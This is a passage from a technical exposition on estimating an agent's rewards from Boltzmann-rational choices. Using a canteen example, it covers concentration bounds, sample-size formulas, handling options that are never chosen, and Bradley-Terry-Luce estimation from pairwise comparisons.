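When no such limit is available, Shehab and colleagues use the observed frequency minus ε. They describe this as a good lower bound when the sample is large. In fact it is valid whenever it is positive, because a frequency within ε of the truth can't exceed the truth by more than ε. In the canteen it gives 0.095 − 0.049 = 0.046, and the bound rises to 2.1. That is more than the true difference between curry and salad, so an observer with nothing but the tally can't use this bound to prove that the agent prefers curry to salad by any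 amount. (The frequencies themselves prove it easily, since 65% and 9.5% are much more than 2ε apart.)

When the margins are wide enough, a reward function that hardly changes is consistent with almost anything an agent does. Shehab and colleagues used their margins to study a simulated agent on a grid of 25 squares whose rewards changed five times over 50 steps. They looked for the reward function with the fewest changes that stayed within the margins. With 200,000 recorded trajectories they found 1.1 changes on average, and they needed 8 million to find all five every time. Their margins were wide partly because they estimated separate frequencies for each square at each step, which left less data for each estimate, and partly because they required 99.99% confidence.

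### Why the bound is so much larger than the error

The actual error in the canteen was 0.047. Even with the true κ, the bound is 1.09, 23 times as large. Each inequality in the derivation contributes to the gap.

Hoeffding's inequality allows every frequency to be off by up to 4.9 percentage points, but the largest error was 1.5 points, for curry. This difference accounts for a factor of about 3.2.

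Another factor of 3.2 comes from κ. The bound divides the largest frequency error by the smallest probability, although the two belong to different dishes. Salad's frequency was off by only 0.5 percentage points, or about 5.5% of its true probability, but the bound uses curry's error of 1.5 points, which would be 17% of salad's probability. The mean value theorem adds little slack, since applying it to salad alone gives a limit of 0.055 on the logarithmic error, which was actually 0.054.

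The remaining factor of 2.3 comes from the 2 in the second step, which allows for one dish's logarithm being as wrong as possible in one direction while the average is as wrong as possible in the other. In this tally, the error in the average was less than half the largest error, and it had the same sign as salad's error, so the two partly cancelled.

Some of this was luck, because another 1,000 lunches would give different counts. The usual large-sample approximation, which treats the errors as normally distributed, gives salad's estimate a standard deviation of 0.075 and puts the sup-norm error below about 0.15 in 95% of such samples. A typical sample would have a somewhat larger error than this one, and the bound is still about seven times too large. Much of the remaining gap is due to Hoeffding's inequality, which is looser than Chernoff's for rare options such as salad.

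In the canteen with 1,000 lunches, it is probably better to use the large-sample figure and ignore the bound. But Mourtada points out that this kind of approximation holds for a fixed distribution as the sample grows, not for every distribution at a given sample size. However many lunches the observer records, there could be a dish so unpopular that the agent probably never ate it, in which case the normal approximation and the estimator both fail completely.

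### Options the agent never chooses

The chance that an option with probability p is missing from n choices is (1 − p)^n, or roughly exp(−np) when p is small. Salad is missing from 5.9% of tallies of thirty lunches, but from fewer than one in ten thousand tallies of a hundred lunches. A dish the agent eats once in a thousand lunches on average is missing from 37% of tallies of a thousand lunches.

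Zeros are common in real data. Gandhi and colleagues examined weekly sales at 93 supermarkets in the Chicago area, where the average store stocked 118 kinds of canned tuna and 35% of the weekly sales figures for individual kinds were zero. For toothbrushes the share was 59%. Gandhi and colleagues argue that zeros persist in bigger markets because these also attract more niche products, until the last one to enter barely covers its costs. The expected sales of such a product stay at some constant c however large the market becomes, so the chance that it sells nothing stays near exp(−c).

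The frequency estimator fails for every dish if the agent never chose one of them. If the agent never ate salad, the logarithm of salad's frequency is minus infinity, and so is the average that the formula subtracts from every dish. Setting curry's reward to zero instead of subtracting the average would make only salad's estimate infinite. Maximum likelihood doesn't solve the problem, because lowering salad's reward always makes the observed choices more probable, so no finite value is best.

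Software may not warn that an estimate is infinite. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) estimated the strength of basketball teams from 262 games, using a model in which the log-odds of winning equal the difference in strength. This is Boltzmann choice between two options, with the winner in place of the chosen option. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, while the San Antonio Spurs had won 13 of 17. Standard software estimated the 76ers' strength relative to the Spurs as −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. Both numbers should have been infinite in size. Someone who took them literally would conclude that there was no evidence of a difference between the two teams.

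An option's absence from the data limits only how high its probability could plausibly be. If salad's probability were above 9.5%, the chance of thirty lunches without any salad would be below 5%, so the observer has some reason to think that salad isn't popular. But the tally is consistent with both an agent who mildly dislikes salad and one who would never eat it. Any finite estimate of how much the agent dislikes salad must therefore rely partly on something other than the data.

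### Waiting, adding counts and penalising

The simplest remedy is to wait until the agent has tried every option, which is when the error bound of Abdel Sadek and colleagues begins to apply. In the canteen, 32 lunches are enough to see all three dishes with 95% probability. With a hundred equally popular dishes, it takes 519 lunches on average, and one very unpopular dish can make the wait far longer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may stop being useful for very large menus, because it doesn't cover the long period before the agent has tried everything.

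Waiting also introduces a bias if the observer stops as soon as the last missing option appears. If that option is salad, its count is always one, whether it took three lunches or forty. Salad's frequency at that point averages 24%, although its true probability is 9%, and the logarithm of the frequency is too high by about 0.45 on average. Choosing the number of lunches in advance avoids most of this bias. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead use a bound that holds at all time steps simultaneously, so it remains valid even when the stopping time depends on the data. They also allow for an agent whose tastes change. Both precautions together would raise the canteen's bound after 1,000 lunches from 1.1 to 3.4, even if the agent's tastes never changed.

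Some researchers leave out the options with no sales. This gives them no estimates for those options and can bias the estimates for the others. In demand studies, the reward usually depends on price and on some appeal that the economist can't see. An expensive product that sold at all probably had unusual appeal, so if the economist drops the products that sold nothing, high prices seem to deter buyers less than they do. Gandhi and colleagues found that correcting for the zeros in their tuna data could more than double the estimated sensitivity to price.

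Another remedy is to add a small number c to every count before taking logarithms:

p̂(a) = (N(a) + c)/(n + cA)

Laplace proposed c = 1, which is also what a Bayesian would predict for the next choice after starting with all distributions equally likely. Krichevsky and Trofimov proposed c = 1/2. Either makes every estimate finite, but the result depends heavily on c when an option is missing. Suppose that after 30 lunches the agent has eaten 22 curries, 8 soups and no salad:

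| Added to each count | Curry | Soup | Salad | Sup-norm error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.90 | 1.89 | −4.79 | 3.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 0.62 | −2.21 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.42 | −1.78 | 0.78 |

Adding 1 to every count gives the closest estimates here, where the true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. But an agent with true rewards of 3, 2 and −5 could easily have produced the same tally, and then adding 0.01 would be best by a wide margin. Adding c biases the estimates towards equal rewards, and a larger c biases them more. This bias hardly matters with plenty of data. For the tally of 1,000 lunches, adding 1 to every count reduces the estimated gap between curry and salad by only 0.009.

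Setting c to about 1/2 removes the bias for an option with a small probability but a reasonably large expected count. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of log N(a) is below the logarithm of the average count by about 1/(2np). Adding c to the count raises the logarithm by about c/(np), which cancels the bias when c = 1/2. For salad after 1,000 lunches, the bias without this correction is only 0.005.

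For options that the agent hardly ever chooses, the right c is much smaller. Gandhi and colleagues calculated it numerically and found about 0.08 for an expected count of 0.1 and about 0.01 for an expected count of 0.01. So the observer would need to know the probability to choose the c that estimates it without bias. Gandhi and colleagues instead make two estimates, one with c = 2, which is too high on average, and one with a tiny c, which is too low. They then combine many markets and rely on the products that sell well, for which the two estimates nearly agree. An observer with one menu and no information relating its options to each other can't pool data in this way. In simulations in *Semiparametric Estimation of a CES Demand System* (2015), cruder fixes biased the estimated effect of price, which was too high after dropping the zeros and too low after replacing them with small numbers.

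The best c also depends on what the observer wants to minimise. Mourtada measures error by relative entropy, Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/p̂(a)), which is infinite if the estimate gives zero probability to an option the agent might choose. To keep this error small with very high confidence, Mourtada adds the larger of 1 and ln(1/δ)/A to each count. With three dishes and δ = 0.001, the observer adds 2.3 to each count, to guard against the rarer samples in which a fairly popular dish never appears. The result is optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant in the guarantee is 110,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful in the canteen example. A small relative entropy also does not imply a small sup-norm error, because relative entropy, too, is an average weighted by how often the agent chooses each option.

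The third remedy is to penalise the likelihood, by subtracting something from L(R) when the rewards are extreme. On a single menu this is often the same as adding counts. Adding c Σ_a log P_R(a) to the log-likelihood gives

Σ_a (N(a) + c) log P_R(a)

which is the log-likelihood of a tally with c extra choices of every option. The penalty that Kosmidis and Firth study, based on Jeffreys' prior, is half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters. For one menu, that determinant is proportional to the product of the choice probabilities, so the penalty amounts to c = 1/2. This fits with the calculation above, since the statistician David Firth originally proposed the penalty in 1993 to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood.

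Penalties are more useful when the model has structure and the observer can't simply add to each option's count. Kosmidis and Firth prove that, in logistic regression, the Jeffreys-prior penalty always gives finite estimates as long as the explanatory variables aren't redundant, and that it pulls the fitted probabilities towards one half. It gave the 76ers a finite strength and standard error. *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* (2022) approximates the same estimator with artificial counts, whose total weight grows with the number of parameters.

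A finite estimate can still be very wrong. Suppose an agent chooses between two dishes thirty times, with β = 1. The add-one-half estimator can produce a reward gap of at most log(30.5/0.5) = 4.1, and the usual 95% confidence interval around that estimate extends only to about 7. If the true gap is 10, the interval will always miss it. Kosmidis and Firth describe this as a general side effect of finite estimates: for any sample size, some true values are so extreme that the interval never contains them. To guarantee a sup-norm error when an option is never chosen, the observer needs a limit on the rewards from a source other than the choice counts.

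## How many choices are needed, and how rationality changes the number

An observer planning a study wants to fix the error η and the failure probability δ first, and then find out how many lunches to record. The sup-norm error of the frequency estimator is at most 2/β times the largest error in the logarithm of any frequency. It is therefore at most η if, for every option a,

|log(p̂(a)/p(a))| ≤ βη/2

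The sample size depends on which concentration inequality the observer uses to ensure this.

Start with Hoeffding's inequality, which controls absolute errors. Suppose every frequency is within ε of its true probability, and ε is at most p_min/2. Then no frequency is below p_min/2, and the mean value theorem limits each logarithmic error to 2ε/p_min. This equals βη/2 when ε = βηp_min/4, which respects the limit on ε as long as βη ≤ 2. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound require ln(2A/δ)/(2ε²) choices for this accuracy, so it is enough to have

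n ≥ 8 ln(2A/δ) / (η²β²p_min²)

In the canteen, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and β = 1, suppose the observer wants η = 0.5 with 95% confidence. Any error below 0.5 puts the three dishes in the right order. The formula gives about 18,900 lunches, or 52 years at one a day.

The multiplicative Chernoff bound controls relative errors instead. If every frequency is within a fraction ε of its true probability, and ε ≤ 1/2, each logarithmic error is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is at most 2ε. Now ε = βη/4 is enough, again for βη ≤ 2, and p_min has dropped out of the accuracy requirement. It returns only once, in the exponent of Chernoff's bound, which is smallest for the rarest option. Setting 2A exp(−np_min ε²/3) equal to δ gives

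n ≥ 48 ln(2A/δ) / (η²β²p_min)

For the canteen this is about 10,200 lunches.

### Why relative error saves a factor of p_min

The observed frequency of a rare option fluctuates less than that of a common one. Over 10,000 lunches, its standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points for a dish chosen with probability one half, but only 0.1 points for a dish chosen with probability 1%. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for both dishes because it has to hold for every probability, including one half.

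The observer needs the error to be a small fraction, ε, of p. As *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (2022) notes, the standard deviation of the estimate falls to εp after (1 − p)/(ε²p) samples. Using a fair coin's variance instead would give 1/(4ε²p²) samples. For the dish chosen 1% of the time and a relative error of 10%, that is 250,000 lunches instead of 9,900.

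Chernoff's bound has a larger constant than Hoeffding's inequality, so it sometimes requires more lunches. Hoeffding's inequality requires 1/(6p_min) times as many lunches as Chernoff's bound, where p_min is the probability of the rarest dish. With two equally popular dishes, that is a third as many. With six or more dishes, p_min can't exceed 1/6, so Chernoff's bound never requires more. If the rarest dish has a probability of 0.1%, Chernoff's bound reduces the number of lunches required by a factor of 167.

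The Chernoff formula requires the expected count of the rarest choice, np_min, to be at least 48 ln(2A/δ)/(η²β²). In the canteen example, the rarest choice is salad, and the required count is about 920. The other 9,300 lunches are needed only to reach that expected number of salads.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) prove a result of the same form in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, such as a patrol schedule, and a follower responds to it. Here the follower is Boltzmann-rational, and the leader wants to infer its rewards. If the leader has only one action, the game reduces to choice from a fixed menu, and their sample size is of order ln(A/δ)/(η²β²p_min). They state the result for the average error over all rewards, but their proof bounds the relative error of every frequency, so it also gives a sup-norm guarantee.

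### Eighty-five lunches or ten thousand

The large-sample normal approximation gives a far smaller number. It puts the variance of an estimated reward at

(1/(β²n)) [(1 − 1/A)²/p(a) + (1/A²) Σ_{b≠a} 1/p(b)]

which for salad is 5.56/n. For 1.96 standard deviations to fit within 0.5, the observer needs about 85 lunches, including seven or eight salads. This counts only salad's error, which is the largest source of uncertainty, and allowing for all three dishes raises the figure to about 90.

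Some of the gap between 85 and 10,200 comes from simplifications that keep the formula short. With three dishes, 4/3 can replace the 2 in the error bound. The observer can also solve −log(1 − ε) = 0.375 for ε instead of using the cruder limit 2ε. Together, these changes raise the allowed relative error from 12.5% to 31%, and Chernoff's bound then guarantees the same accuracy after about 1,630 lunches. This calculation is more useful than the short formula for planning how much data to collect.

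With the remaining factor of 19, the guarantee holds at the stated sample size for every reward function whose rarest choice has a probability of at least 9%. The normal approximation is slightly optimistic at 85 lunches. It puts the chance of a sup-norm error above 0.5 at 5%, but adding up the binomial probabilities gives about 7%. Most of these errors occur when the tally has three salads or fewer.

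The normal approximation is good enough for planning a study of a small menu if the observer expects at least ten or so choices of the rarest option and adds a margin. Chernoff's bound is for proofs, and for cases where a missed error would be serious and the observer can't check the approximation. Hoeffding's inequality is mainly useful when the menu is short and its options are similarly popular, or when choices depend on earlier ones, since Azuma's inequality extends it to that case.

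### No method can do much better

Le Cam's two-point method shows that no estimator can avoid the dependence on p_min. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) applies the same method to a different estimation problem. The method uses two agents whose choices look almost the same, but whose rewards are too far apart for one estimate to be within η of both. An estimator that worked for both agents could also be used to tell them apart, so it needs at least as many choices as the best possible test between them.

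Two agents have the same tastes, except that the second likes salad less by an amount g, relative to every other dish. The first agent chooses salad, its rarest choice, with probability p. After normalisation, their rewards for salad differ by g(1 − 1/A). This difference is 2η when g = 2ηA/(A − 1), and for any larger g, no single estimate is within η of both rewards.

The evidence that one choice provides is the relative entropy between the two agents' choice distributions. Only the odds of salad differ, by a factor of exp(−βg), so the relative entropy is

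D = βgp + log(1 − p(1 − exp(−βg))) ≤ p(βg)²/2

A difference in the reward for a dish changes the agent's behaviour only in proportion to how often the agent eats that dish, which is why p appears here.

Relative entropy adds up over independent choices, so n lunches provide nD. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality turns this into a limit on any test. In the version proved in *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017), the probabilities of the two possible mistakes sum to at least 0.69 exp(−nD). If the observer may fail with probability at most δ for each agent, this sum can't exceed 2δ. Since g is at most 4η, it follows that

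n ≥ ln(0.34/δ) / (8η²β²p)

For small βη, p is nearly the same for both agents, and the bound depends on η, β and p_min in the same way as the Chernoff formula, but with a very different constant. In the canteen example, the second agent has rewards of 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and the exact value of D is 0.063, so any method that is 95% reliable for both agents needs at least 31 lunches. The normal approximation gives 85, which is within a factor of three of the minimum.

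The two-point argument involves only one rare option, so it doesn't produce the ln A in the upper bound. Wu and colleagues compare A − 1 distributions, each with a different rare option made slightly more likely, and obtain a lower bound of order ln(A/δ)/(ε²p_min) for learning all the probabilities to within a fraction ε. Deciding when to stop as the data arrive doesn't help much. *An unbiased estimate for the mean of a {0,1} random variable* (2013) gives a lower bound of order 1/(ε²p) on the average number of samples for a single probability, and the bound covers such methods.

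For an agent whose tastes have settled, the bound of Abdel Sadek and colleagues implies a sample size that grows as 1/p_min². Chernoff's bound shows that growth as 1/p_min is enough, so their bound is not tight, at least in this case.

### Replacing p_min with a range of rewards

All the formulas require p_min, which the observer doesn't know before seeing any choices. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) points out that without a positive lower limit on a probability, no sample size fixed in advance can guarantee a given relative accuracy. The observer could keep recording until every dish has been chosen a set number of times, but then can't say beforehand how long the study will take.

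As with κ, a limit on the rewards can supply the missing number. Let Δ be the largest possible difference between two rewards. Dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by exp(βR(a)) gives

p(a) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{b≠a} exp(β(R(b) − R(a)))) ≥ 1 / (1 + (A − 1)exp(βΔ))

The worst case is a menu with one bad dish and A − 1 equally good ones. Putting this into the Chernoff formula gives a sample size that the observer can calculate in advance:

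n ≥ 48 ln(2A/δ) (1 + (A − 1)exp(βΔ)) / (η²β²)

In the canteen Δ = 2, so the observer knows only that p_min is at least 6.3%, and the guarantee requires 14,500 lunches instead of 10,200. The required number grows roughly as A exp(βΔ)/β², apart from the logarithm. The same exponential appears in bounds for learning from human comparisons.

### Too noisy and too consistent

As β grows, the exponential and the β² change the number of choices needed in opposite directions. The observer divides frequency errors by β, so a small β makes even small errors large. When β is large, the agent hardly ever picks the worse options, so the observer needs to see very many choices to learn how bad they are.

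With two dishes, the normal approximation gives

n = 0.96 / (η²β²p(1 − p))

for 95% confidence, where p is the probability of the better dish. For fixed rewards and fixed η, this is smallest when βΔ tanh(βΔ/2) = 2, or βΔ ≈ 2.4. Such an agent picks the better dish 92% of the time. In the bound for many options, the function to minimise is essentially exp(βΔ)/β², and its minimum is at βΔ = 2.

The table uses Δ = 2, η = 0.1 and 95% confidence. The last two columns come from different methods, so only the pattern within each column is informative.

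| βΔ | How often the agent picks the better of two dishes | Lunches for two dishes, normal approximation | Lunches for ten dishes, Chernoff guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 38,800 | 34 million |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1,950 | 2.9 million |
| 2 | 88.1% | 915 | 1.9 million |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 875 | 2.0 million |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1,360 | 3.5 million |
| 8 | 99.97% | 17,900 | 48 million |

Any βΔ between 1 and 4 keeps the number of lunches needed within about a factor of two of the minimum. Below this range, where choices are noisier, the number grows as 1/β², so halving β roughly quadruples it. Above this range, where choices are more consistent, the number eventually grows exponentially as β increases.

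People may often choose fairly consistently. Wu and colleagues cite laboratory experiments on games that put β between 4 and 16 when rewards run from 0 to 1. For two options with rewards of 0 and 1, βΔ is also between 4 and 16, above the most informative value. Most real pairs of options are closer together, so βΔ is smaller. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, with β from 0.5 to 16, the error shrank more slowly when β was small and varied more when β was large, especially early on.

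Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found a similar pattern in sequential problems. They simulated agents in small random MDPs with ten states and two actions, and computed the probability an ideal Bayesian observer would assign to the true reward function among 64 candidates. The observer did badly when β was extreme, and with enough data it did better with a Boltzmann agent at β = 10 than with a perfectly rational one. They also proved that Boltzmann behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect rationality. This advantage depends on a correct model of the agent. When the simulated agents had systematic biases and the observer treated them as merely noisy, the result could be worse than keeping the prior.

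In simulations, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that underestimating β increased the error in the reward values but hardly worsened the resulting behaviour.

More consistent choices make it steadily easier to detect which option an agent prefers, but they make it easier to measure the strength of that preference only up to a point. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) studies detection in ratings where people pick the better of two AI models' answers. If people prefer one model with probability 1/2 + d, about 2.63/d² judgments give a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. For a model that wins 56% of the time, that means about 730 judgments. Among pairs with at least 200 judgments on Chatbot Arena, a public site for such comparisons, the median d was 0.32, for which 26 judgments are enough.

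### Close calls

The best value of βΔ comes from comparing agents who have the same rewards but different levels of noise. An observer usually can't change how noisy someone is, but may be able to choose which decisions to watch. With β and η fixed, the two-dish formula is smallest at p = 1/2, so the best pairs for measuring a difference in reward to a given accuracy are those the agent finds hardest to choose between.

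This also means that the exponential cost of consistency is a feature of the fixed menu. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, study binary choices in which d features vary at random and a weighted sum of them determines the choice probability. Ignoring logarithms, the number of choices needed to learn the relative weights to within ε is

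d/(β²ε²) for β below about 1
d/(βε²) for β between about 1 and 1/ε
d/ε for larger β

Consistency never hurts when the features are random, because close calls keep occurring and a consistent agent's answers to them locate the weights precisely. The overall size of the weights is harder to learn. *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE* (2026) proves that if the true size is about r, the average error of any estimator based on n choices is at least of order √(r³/n) in the worst case. Estimating r to within a given percentage therefore takes a number of choices proportional to r, which grows far more slowly than an exponential.

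Wu and colleagues use the same effect in their games. When the follower nearly always gives the same response, their method replaces the leader's strategy with an equal mix of that strategy and a random one, to try to make the follower's choice less predictable. This substantially improved the estimates for fairly rational followers, but the estimates still got worse as β rose further.

Close decisions are informative even when the agent isn't noisy. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers an agent who makes yes-or-no decisions without knowing the right answer. Its main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 1 − c, and the observer wants to find c. An optimal doctor treats a patient if and only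 if the probability of a heart attack is at least c. For example, a doctor with c = 0.2 considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and treats anyone whose risk is 20% or more.

The observer knows each patient's risk and sees the doctor's decisions. Any value of c that fits all of them lies between the riskiest untreated patient and the least risky treated one. To find c to within ε, the observer only needs to see one patient with a risk just above c and one just below, each within ε of it. Suppose each of these two bands contains at least a share p_c ε of patients, where p_c is roughly the density of patients near the threshold. The chance that m patients include none from a given band is at most exp(−mp_c ε), so

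m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

patients are enough. If patients' risks are uniform between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and the observer can find c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence from 185 decisions. If most cases are clear-cut and p_c is only 0.1, it takes about 1,850. Laidlaw and Russell prove that for some decision problems no method succeeds with fewer than ln(1/(2δ))/(8p_c ε), which has the same dependence on p_c and ε. When every patient is certainly sick or certainly healthy, all optimal doctors make the same decisions whatever their c, and no amount of data can reveal it.

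The uncertainty in this model is about the patient's condition, whereas β describes noise in the agent's own choices. The doctor's decisions contain no noise to average out, so the number of choices needed grows as 1/ε instead of 1/η².

Doctors can also be systematically suboptimal. If a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but uses them optimally, and the observer knows this, the same formula holds with p_c calculated for the risks implied by those two measurements. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, the number of decisions needed for the guarantee grows as 1/ε², and the guarantee requires an additional smoothness condition. If the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal on average, even unlimited data may not determine c.

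All these results assume that the observer knows every patient's risk, and Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that in practice this is rarely the case.

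## Learning from comparisons and changing menus

So far, the agent has chosen from the same full menu every time, but often it sees only some of the options at once. For example, a person hired to rate AI answers usually sees two side by side. Overall choice frequencies are then misleading because they depend on the alternatives offered with each option. Salad could win most of its comparisons just because the canteen only offers it alongside an unpopular dish.

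The Bradley-Terry-Luce model applies Boltzmann choice to whatever is on offer. For two options,

P(a beats b) = exp(βR(a)) / (exp(βR(a)) + exp(βR(b))) = σ(β(R(a) − R(b)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). On a larger menu, the sum in the denominator runs over the options on that menu. The rewards don't change from menu to menu, so the model relies on Luce's axiom.

Whether the observer can recover the rewards depends on the comparison graph, which has a point for each option and a line between any two options that the agent has compared or that have appeared on the same menu. If the graph falls into two separate pieces, adding 10 to every reward in one piece changes none of the choice probabilities, so no amount of data can show how rewards in one piece compare with rewards in the other. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo, 2021)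 cites the classical result that the comparison probabilities determine the rewards, up to a constant, exactly when the graph is connected.

A finite maximum likelihood estimate needs more than that. If no option in some group ever lost to an option outside it, raising the whole group's rewards always makes the data more probable, so the estimates grow without bound. The same thing happened with the basketball team that lost all its games, but here it can affect a whole division of teams.

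Comparing A − 1 pairs in a chain is enough to connect A options. If the observer picks pairs at random, the graph of comparisons is likely to be disconnected until the share of pairs compared exceeds about (log A)/A. For 200 options, that is 2.6% of all pairs, which means comparing each option with about five others.

### Estimating one gap in several ways

Suppose the agent compares each pair of the canteen's three dishes 100 times. The true rewards are again 1 for curry, 0 for soup and −1 for salad, with β = 1. The agent chooses curry over soup 75 times, soup over salad 70 times and curry over salad 90 times. The observer wants to know how much better curry is than salad.

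The direct estimate is the log-odds log(90/10) = 2.20. Its standard error is about 1/√(mp(1 − p)) for m comparisons and a true winning probability p, which gives 0.31 here. The observer can also make an indirect estimate through soup, by adding log(75/25) = 1.10 and log(70/30) = 0.85 to get 1.95. Each of these two contests is closer, so its log-odds can be estimated more precisely, but the two variances add, so the standard error of the sum is 0.32.

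Maximum likelihood uses all 300 comparisons. As with a single menu, setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero makes each dish's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Curry has 165 wins, soup 95 and salad 40, and the rewards that reproduce these totals are 1.08, −0.09 and −0.99. The gap between curry and salad is 2.07. In large samples, the MLE acts as a weighted average of the direct and indirect estimates, with weights inversely proportional to their variances. Here the weights are 52% and 48%, and the standard error is 0.22. With larger menus, the same condition applies to the number of times the agent chose each option. Three hundred choices from the full menu of three would give a standard error of 0.21, so seeing only pairs reduces precision only slightly here.

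Penalised maximum likelihood subtracts a multiple of Σ_a R(a)² from the log-likelihood, which keeps the estimates finite even when one group never loses. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, set the size of the penalty by a formula that suits their proofs, and use it in simulations with 200 options. Applied to the three dishes, the same formula would shrink the estimated gap from 2.07 to 1.19. Their theorem still holds, because the bias is of the same order as the random error and the theorem leaves the constant unspecified. With a small menu and a finite MLE, a much weaker penalty or none is better.

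The spectral method, also called rank centrality, uses a random walk instead of the likelihood. A walker standing on one dish picks one of the other two at random, and moves there with a probability equal to the share of comparisons that the new dish won against the current one. Otherwise the walker stays put. From curry, the walker moves to soup with probability ½ × 0.25 = 12.5% and to salad with probability 5%. From salad, the probabilities are 45% for curry and 35% for soup. The walker drifts towards dishes that win, and in the long run spends 69.3% of the time on curry, 22.2% on soup and 8.5% on salad.

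If the shares were the true probabilities, the long-run fractions would be exactly proportional to exp(βR(a)). To see this, multiply the fraction of time on a by the chance of moving from a to b. The result is proportional to

exp(βR(a)) exp(βR(b)) / (exp(βR(a)) + exp(βR(b)))

which is the same with a and b swapped. Equal traffic flows in both directions between every pair, so the fractions don't change. They are also the shares in which the agent would choose from the full menu. The observer can thus take logarithms, divide by β and normalise, just as in the frequency estimator. This gives a gap of 2.10.

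| Estimator | Comparisons used | Estimated gap (true value 2) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds through soup | 200 | 1.95 | 0.32 |
| Direct log-odds | 100 | 2.20 | 0.31 |
| Spectral method | 300 | 2.10 | 0.227 |
| Maximum likelihood | 300 | 2.07 | 0.222 |

The spectral method is a little less accurate than the MLE because it weights comparisons differently. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, derive an approximation in which the error from each pair carries an extra factor proportional to exp(βR(a)) + exp(βR(b)), so comparisons that involve popular options count for too much. In the example, the direct estimate gets a weight of 62% instead of 52%. The loss of accuracy is negligible here, but if the rewards were 3, 0 and −3, the spectral method would need about three times as many comparisons as the MLE for the same large-sample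 accuracy. There seems to be little reason to use it on small problems, where the MLE is an ordinary logistic regression.

### How the choice of pairs affects the error

Direct and indirect evidence about the gap between two options combines in the same way as electrical resistors. If each compared pair is a resistor with resistance 1/(β²mp(1 − p)), the large-sample variance of the MLE's estimate of the gap is the effective resistance between the two options. The error is therefore smaller when several short chains of compared pairs connect the options than when a single long chain does.

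Suppose an observer can collect 19,900 comparisons among 200 options that the agent likes almost equally, with β = 1. Comparing every pair once gives a standard error of 0.2 for the reward gap between any two options. Arranging the options in a chain and comparing each neighbouring pair 100 times gives a standard error of 2.8 for the gap between the two ends.

Li and colleagues prove a sup-norm bound for the penalised MLE on any connected graph. Let L be the number of comparisons per compared pair, and let d_max and d_min be the largest and smallest numbers of opponents that any option has. Let Δ be the largest gap between any two rewards, and Δ_E the largest gap between two options that the agent actually compares. The bound also uses the algebraic connectivity λ₂. This is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each option's number of opponents on the diagonal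 and −1 for each compared pair. It is zero if the graph is disconnected and small if the graph has a bottleneck. With a suitable penalty and probability at least 1 − O(A⁻⁴),

‖R̂ − R‖∞ ≤ (C/(βλ₂)) [exp(2βΔ_E)(d_max/d_min)√((A + r)/L) + exp(βΔ_E)√(d_max(log A + r)/L)]

where r = βΔ_E + log(βΔ) and C is an unspecified constant. The theorem requires L to be large enough to make the right-hand side small (before dividing by β), and also, for technical reasons, no larger than A⁸exp(5βΔ_E) max(1, βΔ).

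If the agent compares every pair, λ₂ = A and the bound shrinks as √(log A/(AL)) for a fixed range of rewards. If it compares only neighbors in a chain, λ₂ is about π²/A² and the bound grows as A^2.5. This is far too loose, because the standard error of the estimated reward difference between the two ends of the chain grows only as √A. Li and colleagues show that their bound is nearly optimal only for sufficiently regular graphs.

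The exponentials contain Δ_E rather than Δ, so the observer can keep them small by comparing options that are close in reward, even if the best and worst options are far apart. Suppose β = 1 and two dishes differ by 8. In 1,000 direct comparisons, the worse dish has a 72% chance of never winning, which would make the estimated gap infinite. If three other dishes lie between them at equal intervals, the observer can instead make 250 comparisons for each of the four steps. The worse dish in each pair then wins about 30 times, and the standard error of the estimated total gap is 0.39.

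With steps of a fixed size, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows as the square of βΔ instead of exponentially. But this method needs suitable dishes in between, and the observer has to know roughly where they lie. It also doesn't help with small gaps, because for a fixed number of comparisons, going through a dish halfway between two others is more accurate than comparing them directly only if βΔ exceeds about 3.3.

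### Randomly chosen pairs

Theorists know most about comparison graphs in which each pair is included independently with probability q, known as Erdős–Rényi graphs. Chen, Fan and colleagues proved that both the spectral method and the penalised MLE achieve the best possible sup-norm rate on such graphs when the range of rewards is fixed. In the form that Gao and colleagues give for the spectral method and the unpenalised MLE,

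‖R̂ − R‖∞ ≤ (C/β)√(log A/(AqL))

with probability at least 1 − O(A⁻¹⁰), provided that Aq is well above log A. The constant C depends on βΔ. Since AqL is roughly the number of comparisons involving each option, that number has to grow only logarithmically with the size of the menu. Going from 100 options to 10,000 doubles it.

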